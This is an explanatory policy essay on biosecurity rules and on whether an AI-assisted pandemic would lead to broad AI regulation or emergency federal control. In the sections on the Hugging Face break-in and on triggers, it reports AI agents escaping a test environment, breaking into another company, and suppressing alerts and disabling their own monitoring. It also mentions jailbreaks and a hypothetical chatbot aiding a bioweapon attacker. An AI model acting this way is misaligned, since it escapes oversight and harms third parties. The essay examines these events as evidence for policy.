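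The White House issued a new DNA synthesis screening policy on 5 November 2026. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative call the system workable for federally funded science and ask Congress to extend it to everyone else. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening tools that have passed tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2024 framework had relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, as the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The new policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory.

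The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and applies to buyers with federal life-sciences funding. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* reports that California has additional requirements for its public universities. No federal statute yet requires every supplier to screen, and a future president could withdraw the policy. NIST's duties also depend on money that Congress has not guaranteed.

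Congress already has bills it could pass. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and the House has its own bipartisan bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too.

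### China's biosecurity law

China produced a general statute much faster. Its legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law in October 2020, less than a year after the first known COVID-19 cases, and the law took effect in April 2021. It covers epidemics, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, human genetic data and biological weapons. The law classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations established in China may carry out high- and medium-risk work, and they need official approval or registration. Unlike the American research policies, these rules apply regardless of who funds the work.

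The law passed quickly in large part because legislators had already held a first reading in October 2019, before anyone had identified the new disease, and President Xi Jinping called for faster work on it in February 2020. Passing it did not require officials to accept that a laboratory had caused the pandemic, a theory the Chinese government has always rejected. The law leaves much of the detail to ministries and does not create an independent body to investigate accidents, so outsiders find it hard to judge how well officials enforce it.

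In the spring of 2004, the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infected nine people and killed one of them. Investigators traced the outbreak to the laboratory within weeks, and that November China's central government issued national regulations for laboratories handling pathogens.

### Why the responses differed so much

| Incident | Deaths | First federal rule | Time taken | Form |
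|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague order, 1995 | None | Registration for transfers of select agents | 11 months to the act, 23 to the rules | Statute |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | Criminal ban on unjustified possession, then registration of holders | 22 days, then 8 months | Statute |
| H5N1 experiments, 2011 | None | Review of federally funded experiments | About 6 months | Executive policy |
| Federal laboratory accidents, 2014 | None | Pause in funding | About 4 months | Executive policy |
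| COVID-19 | 15 to 35 million | Wider review of risky experiments, withdrawn before it took effect | Over 4 years | Executive policy |

The last row of the table covers only rules for research, though governments responded to COVID-19 in many other ways. A natural pandemic would give little reason to regulate laboratories, so people who thought the virus came from animals could reasonably favour a mild response. But even a 10% chance that a research accident caused the pandemic implies 1.5 to 3.5 million expected deaths from research. If governments weigh expected deaths, then doubt about the origin is a poor explanation for why they responded more slowly than they did to the anthrax letters.

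Terrorism explains part of the difference. The 1996 act was mainly a response to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The PATRIOT Act was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. The Bush administration had sent Congress its proposals for that act before doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case. The 2002 act dealt more directly with biology, but Congress passed it while the country was at war and after anthrax had reached Senate offices. The five anthrax deaths alone would probably have led to weaker laws.

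Congress also acted in 2001 and 2002 without knowing who had sent the letters. Everyone could agree that a criminal had used a known bacterium, and this was enough to decide what to forbid. Americans have never reached that kind of agreement about the origin of COVID-19. But agreement on the facts doesn't guarantee a strong law. Everyone knew who had altered H5N1 and how, and the result was a policy on grants. China, by contrast, adopted its law while the origin of the pandemic was still unexplained.

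Having a draft ready seems to matter more for how quickly rules change. The US Justice Department had asked Congress in 1999 to outlaw unjustified possession of biological agents, and the 2002 act could build on the registration system created after Harris's order. China's legislature already had a bill when the pandemic began. Drafts can also go unused for years, as those for compulsory DNA screening have.

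Screening is also a good test of whether a small, organised industry makes regulation easier. A few large companies make much of the DNA sold to order, and many of them want the law to require screening because they bear costs that less careful competitors avoid. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to a rare combination of industry support, biosecurity incidents and bipartisan concern about national security, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. The industry's support has removed one source of opposition, but sixteen years after the first guidance, screening is still not compulsory for every supplier.

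Partisanship fits the events after 2020 well, but it explains the reversals better than the direction of policy. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both tightened control of risky research, but Trump's administration discarded a policy that universities were ready to apply and then took more than a year to write its own. Discarding the policy was easy because the rules depended on presidential authority over grants, and any president can set or undo such rules without waiting for Congress.

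Executive policy can last when neither party attacks it. NIH issued its guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, after scientists called for precautions even though nobody was known to have been harmed. The guidelines are still in use, though they have the same kind of legal footing as the policy that Trump cancelled in 2025. In August 2026 NIH published a draft replacement covering all biological hazards, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) credits the original guidelines with establishing the safety framework for much of today's research.

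Five American incidents are too few to separate these explanations with confidence. The explanation that best fits the binding laws is that people agreed about what kind of event had happened and a bill was already moving through the legislature. A pandemic could kill far more people than COVID-19 without meeting either condition, particularly if its origin remained in dispute.

### What the rules cost researchers

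According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, the government expected the rules introduced after the 2001 anthrax letters to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Some institutions gave up their collections. In October 2001, after the FBI raised no objection, Iowa State University destroyed anthrax samples it had kept for decades. Scientists later said the samples might have helped to trace the letters.

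In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the laws' longer-term effect by comparing grants with published papers on anthrax and Ebola. They found that each paper cost two to five times as much in funding as before the laws. They did not find that scientists had abandoned the field. The higher cost is an uncertain measure of the regulatory burden, because federal biodefence funding grew enormously in the same years and the additional grants may have produced fewer papers per dollar.

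The harm from the 2025 suspension is easier to see, because it stopped work that was under way. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report from 虎嗅网, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a policy against engineered pandemics. Some antibody work also stopped. The report quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

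The American Society for Microbiology warned that the new definitions could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, calls for investment in safer facilities and training instead. The government responds that the policy allows the development of vaccines and treatments and provides for faster review in a declared emergency. Researchers who lost a year or more to the suspension may doubt that the exceptions will work quickly.

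Nobody has a comparable estimate of the benefits. Background checks may have deterred attackers nobody knew about, and cancelling an experiment may have prevented an accident or a useful discovery. The evidence supports only the conclusion that registration made research more expensive without ending it, and that broad suspensions stopped some projects with little connection to pandemics.

### Which lessons apply to AI

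Legislators usually regulate whatever was prominent in the last incident. Congress regulated transfers of pathogens after Harris ordered plague bacteria by post, and regulated possession after the anthrax letters exposed the lack of control over stocks. After a pandemic in which the attacker had used a chatbot, legislators would probably start with chatbots, even if specialised biological software was the greater danger. They would probably also use whatever AI bills were already before them.

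Conditions on research grants, the preferred American tool for controlling dual-use research since 2012, would be much less useful for AI. Universities depend on federal money for biology, so the government can change what they do by changing the terms of their grants. Most frontier AI is paid for by private investors and customers. Government contracts give officials some influence over AI companies, but a rule covering all of them would need a new statute or powers that Congress has already granted.

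Laboratory safety practices may be easier to transfer. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI in biology, building on the reporting that select agent laboratories already do. It also proposes requiring users to prove they have adequate safety arrangements before they can access the most capable biological models. An AI company can apply this requirement when a model runs on its own servers, because it can verify customers, keep records and cut off access.

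The same condition fails once a model's weights are public. A laboratory that gives up a select agent can destroy its vials, and inspectors can look in its freezers. A person can copy an open-weight model in the time it takes to download a large file, and nobody can tell how many copies exist or where they are. A law against possession might persuade companies and universities to delete their copies, but it could not assure a government that an attacker no longer had one. Pathogens multiply too, but growing and storing them takes equipment, skill and time, and mistakes can kill the stock or infect the person handling it.

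Biologists had already faced the problem of free copying with published research. The US advisory board spent a few months trying to keep details of the H5N1 experiments out of journals before giving up, and nobody could have recalled the papers once they were published. DNA screening avoids this problem by checking for danger when someone tries to turn a sequence into physical material. It can work whether the sequence came from a journal, a chatbot or an open-weight model, provided that the screening software recognises the danger and the supplier uses it. Officials could therefore still reduce the danger from a model they could not recall, but only if screening rules covered every supplier.

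## Whether an engineered pandemic would lead to sweeping AI regulation

If AI clearly played a part in an engineered pandemic, governments would probably adopt strict rules on AI in biology. Sweeping regulation, meaning binding limits on how companies train and release the most capable AI for any purpose, is much less likely unless a broad bill is already close to passing. Screening synthetic DNA orders would make a biological attack harder, but it would do nothing about misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some people who worry about misalignment hope that a pandemic caused with AI's help would frighten governments into much broader action.

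### Warning shots and focusing events

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that leads people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. Political scientists use an older and looser idea, the focusing event, which has to draw attention to a problem but need not lead to action. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time.

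John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why attention to a problem often doesn't change policy. In Kingdon's account, policy changes when people recognise a problem, advocates already have a solution, and the political mood favours it, all at the same time. This opens a "policy window", which may soon close. For example, Congress had failed to agree on a general oil-spill law since the 1970s. The problem became urgent in March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress passed a law in August 1990, and much of it came from earlier proposals.

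A pandemic fits Birkland's definition imperfectly. The deaths would build up over weeks and across the world, and the public might not learn about AI's part in them until months later, after most people had decided what had gone wrong.

Some advocates of a halt to frontier AI development judge possible warning shots by eight criteria. The table lists each criterion and how well these advocates think a pandemic would meet it.

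| Criterion | What it requires | A pandemic caused with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Plausible, because AI may allow more people to attempt an attack |
| Timely | Governments still have time to act | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Yes |
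| Sudden | The harm comes fast enough to create a shared moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | The event surprises people enough to change their minds | Yes |
| Attribution | People see AI as a cause, rightly or wrongly | Doubtful, because AI help is hard to prove |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, because AI would also help to fight the disease |
| Response available | A developed policy has well-placed supporters | Depends on preparation more than on the event |

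They conclude that a suitable warning shot may never come and that nobody should wait for one. If anything, the table overstates how surprising an engineered pandemic would be. Biosecurity specialists and AI companies have predicted such an attack for years, so many people would take it as confirmation of what they already believed about AI.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting sweeping regulation after a pandemic depends on five claims:

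1. People believe that AI helped to cause the pandemic.
2. Their anger falls on AI, and not only on whoever released the pathogen.
3. They want restraints on AI more than they want AI that protects them.
4. A workable law is ready.
5. The law covers general AI, and not only biology.

If each of the five claims had a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five are true would be only 17%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the arithmetic shows why someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Strong controls could also come about without this chain of events if a president used emergency powers instead of waiting for Congress.

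### Whether people would blame AI

People might readily believe that AI had helped. Most Americans came to believe without proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and AI companies have spent years warning that their products could be dangerous. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that had warned investors of such risks would struggle to persuade a jury that they were far-fetched.

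However, believing that AI helped cause the pandemic may not be enough to pass a law without proof. Wide support for the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory did not bring quick or lasting rules on research, and it would probably be harder to prove that AI helped someone make a pathogen than to prove a leak. Legislators who opposed regulation could reasonably ask for an investigation first.

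Even if everyone agreed that AI had helped, they might not direct their anger at AI, but the Fukushima disaster suggests that they could. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami left about 18,000 people dead or missing in Japan and wrecked a nuclear plant. The Japanese government has linked one death to radiation from the plant. Within four months the German parliament had voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. Germans blamed nuclear power in general, although the accident had happened in another country, after a tsunami that Germany had little reason to fear. Germany already had a 2002 law for closing its reactors, which made the decision easier.

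But Germany had no attacker to blame. When somebody uses an ordinary product to commit mass murder, the public usually blames the murderer. Timothy McVeigh built the Oklahoma City bomb in 1995 largely from ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Congress passed an antiterrorism act the next year, but it did not order controls on sales of the fertiliser until 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security had still not issued final rules ten years later. Like fertiliser, AI has many honest users and a well-organised industry behind it.

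The public already views AI less favourably than it viewed fertiliser. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, reads the November 2026 midterm elections as a message that voters are "unhappy about AI". Neither the survey nor the elections measured what people would support after a disaster, and the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and epidemics did not cover the political response. The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a pandemic would add to existing public hostility toward AI.

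### Restraint or protective AI

After a pandemic, people would want vaccines, treatments and early warning of the next one, and AI companies would offer to supply them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine how the companies might respond if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. The companies could argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could argue that it had been too stupid to notice and that a smarter model would fix this.

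Both arguments would be effective because they would be partly true. After researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the company added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's account of that summer's AI policy disputes. After a pandemic, a company could plausibly announce a similar fix within weeks, well before Congress had voted on anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports much stricter regulation but also expects the same AI systems to be "among our best tools" against careless or malicious uses of AI.

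The best reply is that governments can restrict AI while using it for defence. Governments already let hospitals use dangerous drugs that the public cannot buy, and Anthropic similarly limits access to its strongest model. A law could give vaccine developers full access and limit everyone else's. That would answer the companies' argument about biology, but it would not slow the development of general AI. If the newest general model were the best tool for designing vaccines, a government that wanted vaccines would have a reason to let the company train the next one.

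Demand for protective AI would probably be strongest during the outbreak. If AI restrictions have a better chance later, their supporters would have to keep attention on the issue until vaccines had ended the emergency. Kingdon's policy windows, the short periods when major policy change is possible, may close before then.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A recent incident shows how American institutions react when AI is clearly responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Within days it was public knowledge that OpenAI's AI had carried it out, and there was no human attacker to blame. Because nobody died, the aftermath is better evidence of how fast institutions move than of how far they would go after a pandemic.

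The first bills appeared two days later. One would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would hold that power, according to *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* (Sweezy, 2026). On the same day, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from leading AI developers. The break-in had little influence on this second bill. Its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, which they had published in draft nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

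After that, Congress slowed down. In late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative, was still pressing for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Another group of senators was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, but LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that their main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

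*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which the Republican senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should be liable for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would put China ahead.

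A day earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Basu describes it as a formal acceptance of self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

Lawsuits went further than legislation. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second case on 16 November. He wants a judge to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any resulting profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes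 after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents and had disclosed 27 of them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

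Bonta relied on general laws that do not mention AI, so other states could bring similar cases after a pandemic without waiting for new statutes. But a court order would bind only the company in the case. The break-in led to bills within days and a state lawsuit within four months, but no federal statute, and at the end of November Stanton reported that federal AI legislation had largely stalled. A law followed the anthrax letters of 2001 within weeks, but people then feared another attack and the president wanted the law. A pandemic would also make people fear another attack, but it might not change the president's view of AI.

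The elections may matter more than the break-in. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leaders call AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Parthasarathy was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate.

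### What Congress has ready

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the response to a shock can have little to do with its cause. The terrorists behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 were based mainly in Afghanistan, but the United States later overthrew the government of Iraq because some American officials had already wanted to. In *Will there be warning shots?* Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians could use a disaster caused by fairly weak AI to ban work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but only if people in government had prepared for the opportunity.

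Their main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19, which they think should have led to a ban on the riskiest pathogen research whether or not a laboratory caused it. When they wrote in August 2025, such research was continuing largely without restriction. The United States banned federal funding for it in July 2026, which has weakened the example, though the ban came six years late and covers only one country's grants.

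A law can also address problems beyond the accident that gets it passed. Senator Estes Kefauver spent years trying to pass a bill to regulate the American drug industry, mainly because drug prices were high. In the summer of 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. That October Congress passed a version of Kefauver's bill that required companies to prove that new drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The final law left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices. Supporters of AI regulation could likewise add rules on misalignment to a law about biological attacks, if they had written the rules beforehand and nobody powerful objected.

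The broadest text available is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Spencer Fane, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety information and submit to independent checks, and it would protect whistleblowers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes similar duties in the FRONTIER Act, including reporting serious incidents and assessing catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Auditors might find evidence of misalignment under either text, but the final wording would determine whether anyone had to act on it.

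The Great American AI Act would also stop states from enforcing their own safety laws on frontier AI for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress hurriedly passed a weak version, Americans could end up with less regulation of general AI than before the pandemic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the same problem with a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. He judges the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic's published *Policy on the AI Exponential* is stricter, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework.

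Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 deal with misalignment most directly. Stanton describes five principles. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block releases and training. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, and the law would moderate the whole industry's pace. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

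In the newsletter commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) thinks that parts of Amodei's plan amount to something close to a licence to train. Parekh also notes that Amodei would base limits on what a model can do and how well its developer has secured it, rather than on how much computing power went into it. Amodei does not propose a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". To turn his essay into law, somebody would still have to define the thresholds, choose the agency and win enough votes, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay on the same day. They call for shared limits on AI's capabilities but, as Parekh points out, give the government no role in enforcing them.

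Biosecurity proposals are simpler and would face less opposition. Besides the bills on DNA screening, Congress could draw on a RAND report from August 2026. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the report lists nine measures, such as limiting access to the most dangerous biological data, controlling the materials needed for a weapon and watching for signs of misuse. These are reasonable responses to a biological attack, but almost none would affect a general AI system pursuing the wrong aims.

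| Proposal | Stage | Main method | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, drawn from the Great American AI Act draft | House bill | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Could bring it to light |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Federal power to shut down or restrict models | Could stop a system once officials had noticed the danger |
| Amodei's principles | Essay | Tests, power to block training, limits on pace | Direct |
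| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Senate bill | Screening of DNA orders | None |
| RAND's measures | Research report | Controls on biological data and materials | Very little |

If lawmakers asked experts what would have prevented the pandemic, the experts would favour the narrower proposals. Those in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected a large benefit from keeping model parameters private, protecting models against jailbreaks and making DNA screening compulsory. Keeping parameters private would affect general-purpose AI, because a company cannot withhold only the dangerous part of a model. The other two measures would do little to change a misaligned system.

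Some people in and around the technology industry think that even narrow rules could do harm. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* makes this argument for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies. It points out that in 2023 experts warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy, and some called for a ban on open models. By early 2024, RAND had found that the models of the time did not increase the risk of an attack, and OpenAI had found that GPT-4 gave at most mild help. ITIF concluded that early regulation would have held back innovation without making anyone safer, and preferred to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

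The argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because models have improved and Anthropic has reported possible attempts at misuse. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices, so ITIF was right that people can be more alarmed than the evidence justifies. After a pandemic that AI was proven to have helped cause, critics could no longer call regulation premature, but they would complain that Congress was regulating in a panic. Congress had years of hearings to draw on when it responded to thalidomide, which suggests that the best protection against panic is to write the law before a disaster.

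### Triggers agreed in advance

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposes agreeing in advance on what would signal an emergency, so that officials don't have to argue about what an event means while it is happening. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting because the team had already agreed that the sign of an emergency would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data from the area showed no unusual rise in cases.

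Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI in biology, each with an action attached. If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert, the action would be independent testing of models before release. If someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, the action would be watermarking and tracing for biological design software. If there is proof that AI has greatly reduced the need for practical laboratory experience, the action would be wider screening of DNA orders, automated laboratories and benchtop DNA printers.

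The main advantage of such triggers is that nobody has to establish how a pandemic began. Evaluators can measure what a model does before anyone is harmed, and a law could require action when a result passed a set level. Choosing that level is difficult. Bill Gates has said that AI crossed a threshold in its capacity for biological attacks in 2026. Panjabi agrees, but complains that nothing followed because nobody had decided in advance what should. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". These statements can all be true if they refer to different thresholds, but a regulator would have to choose one.

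Panjabi's triggers would not detect misalignment, though others could. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable the systems monitoring them. A law could require a developer to stop using a model internally after such a finding until outside evaluators approved a fix. Companies would probably resist a rule that could halt their most valuable work, but they would find it harder to argue that the event was too vague to identify.

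### A proven case and a disputed one

Suppose again that a pandemic kills 3% of the world's people. Police in the United States find the attacker's computer. It contains months of conversations in which an American company's chatbot solved a laboratory problem that the attacker had been unable to solve. Virologists match the conversations to unusual features of the pathogen's genome.

Within days, the company would block most questions about dangerous pathogens and announce a better filter. State attorneys general would sue it under general laws, as Bonta sued OpenAI. Members of Congress would reintroduce earlier bills, probably the kill-switch bill and some form of the FRONTIER Act, and add requirements drawn from the case: identity checks for people who want help with pathogens, record-keeping by companies, tests of models' biological abilities before release, and screening of DNA orders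 by every supplier. AI companies already support compulsory DNA screening and might accept the rest, perhaps in return for a national law that replaces state laws. A president would be very unlikely to veto the biological parts.

Rules on misalignment would have the best chance of passing as part of a testing requirement. An agency that tested models for biological risks could also test them for loss of control, and Amodei's plan already covers both with the same power to block a model. If the definitions were ready, a senator would need to add only a few lines. Limits on the pace of AI research would be much harder to add, because they have no obvious connection to the attack and opponents would point out that the country needed better AI to design vaccines. The likely result is a strict law on AI in biology, with a reasonable chance of mandatory testing for other dangers and a small chance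 of any limit on how fast AI advances.

Regulation could be broader if the attacker had used an open-weight model, because the developer could not respond by repairing a filter or closing an account. Congress could not recall the existing copies, but it might ban companies from releasing the weights of future models above some level of capability. That rule would apply to general AI, even though lawmakers had passed it because of biology. It would keep dangerous models away from attackers but would not make those models better aligned.

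In the disputed case, the pandemic kills the same number of people, but police find no attacker. A newspaper publishes what appears to be a conversation between the attacker and a chatbot. The chatbot's developer calls it a forgery and says it deleted its records from that period under its normal policy. Scientists agree that someone engineered the pathogen but disagree about who did it and whether AI helped. Most of the public blames AI anyway.

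Congress would then find it easiest to pass measures that make sense whether or not AI helped, such as DNA screening, disease monitoring and vaccine funding. Supporters of AI regulation would say that even a modest chance that AI had helped justified tests and limits. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about COVID-19 and pathogen research. Opponents would ask why Congress should punish an American industry over a document that might be fake, and an inquiry would give undecided members a reason to wait. Families could sue the company, but they would have to prove that it had contributed to the deaths, and most of the evidence would be missing.

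States would have more freedom to act. California and New York already have frontier AI laws, which they could strengthen without any finding about the pandemic's origin. The largest companies could not easily avoid such big markets. States would lose that freedom if Congress had already passed a law like the Great American AI Act, with its three-year block on state rules.

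## Emergency powers as a route to state control of AI companies

After a pandemic, a president could act against AI companies without waiting for Congress, because several existing laws apply to them. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two strongest models offline, although nobody had declared an emergency. But the letter only concerned who could use those models, and it was in effect for less than three weeks. A government that wanted to direct a company's research or own the company would need much stronger powers, which have far less support in American law.

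### Five degrees of control

Most of the relevant powers come from three laws. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American economic sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports, including software and technical knowledge.

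| Degree of control | What the government does | Most likely legal power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Makes companies disclose training runs, test results and security measures | DPA, Title VII | Disclosure alone stops nothing |
| Priority orders | Moves its own orders to the front of the queue | DPA, Title I | Few, since officials do this regularly |
| Control of releases | Decides who may use a model | Export control law, IEEPA | Both require a foreign connection |
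| Direction of research | Tells a company what to build or how to train it | DPA, Title I, read broadly | Untested in court |
| Ownership | Buys shares or seizes the company | DPA, Title III, for buying shares | Seizure would need a new statute and a great deal of money |

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a president could not combine such powers into a full licensing system for AI chips, training and releases, because such a system would almost certainly need new legislation. They thought parts of it were possible, and rated further use of export controls as likely and further use of the DPA as reasonably likely. They also considered a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets a president seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including computers and servers,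 but thought a president was unlikely to use it.

Public health law alone would give the government little control over AI companies. When the health secretary declares a public health emergency, the government can release money and relax hospital rules for 90 days at a time. A 1944 law also lets health officials make regulations to stop disease spreading between states. Neither power was designed for software, and an AI company that had helped an attacker months earlier would not be spreading the disease. A declaration would matter more as a justification for using the other laws.

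The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The law would suit a pandemic that officials blamed on a foreign government, but it gives the president no general power over an American company's dealings with American customers.

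### What the Defense Production Act permits

In October 2023 President Joe Biden used Title VII of the DPA, which covers the collection of information, to require AI developers to report on training, safety tests and the protection of their models' weights. Some Republican officials and industry groups questioned whether this was legal, arguing among other things that the act concerns production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues considered that argument legally dubious. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the precedent still makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI.

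Title I contains two stronger powers. The first lets the government require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's. The second lets it make a company accept a contract, and lets it allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used it since the 1950s, except when Trump and Biden redirected medical supplies during COVID-19.

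According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing power might well qualify after a pandemic. If health agencies reserved a large share of it for designing vaccines and treatments, AI companies would have less for training their next models, so a president could slow frontier AI without intending to.

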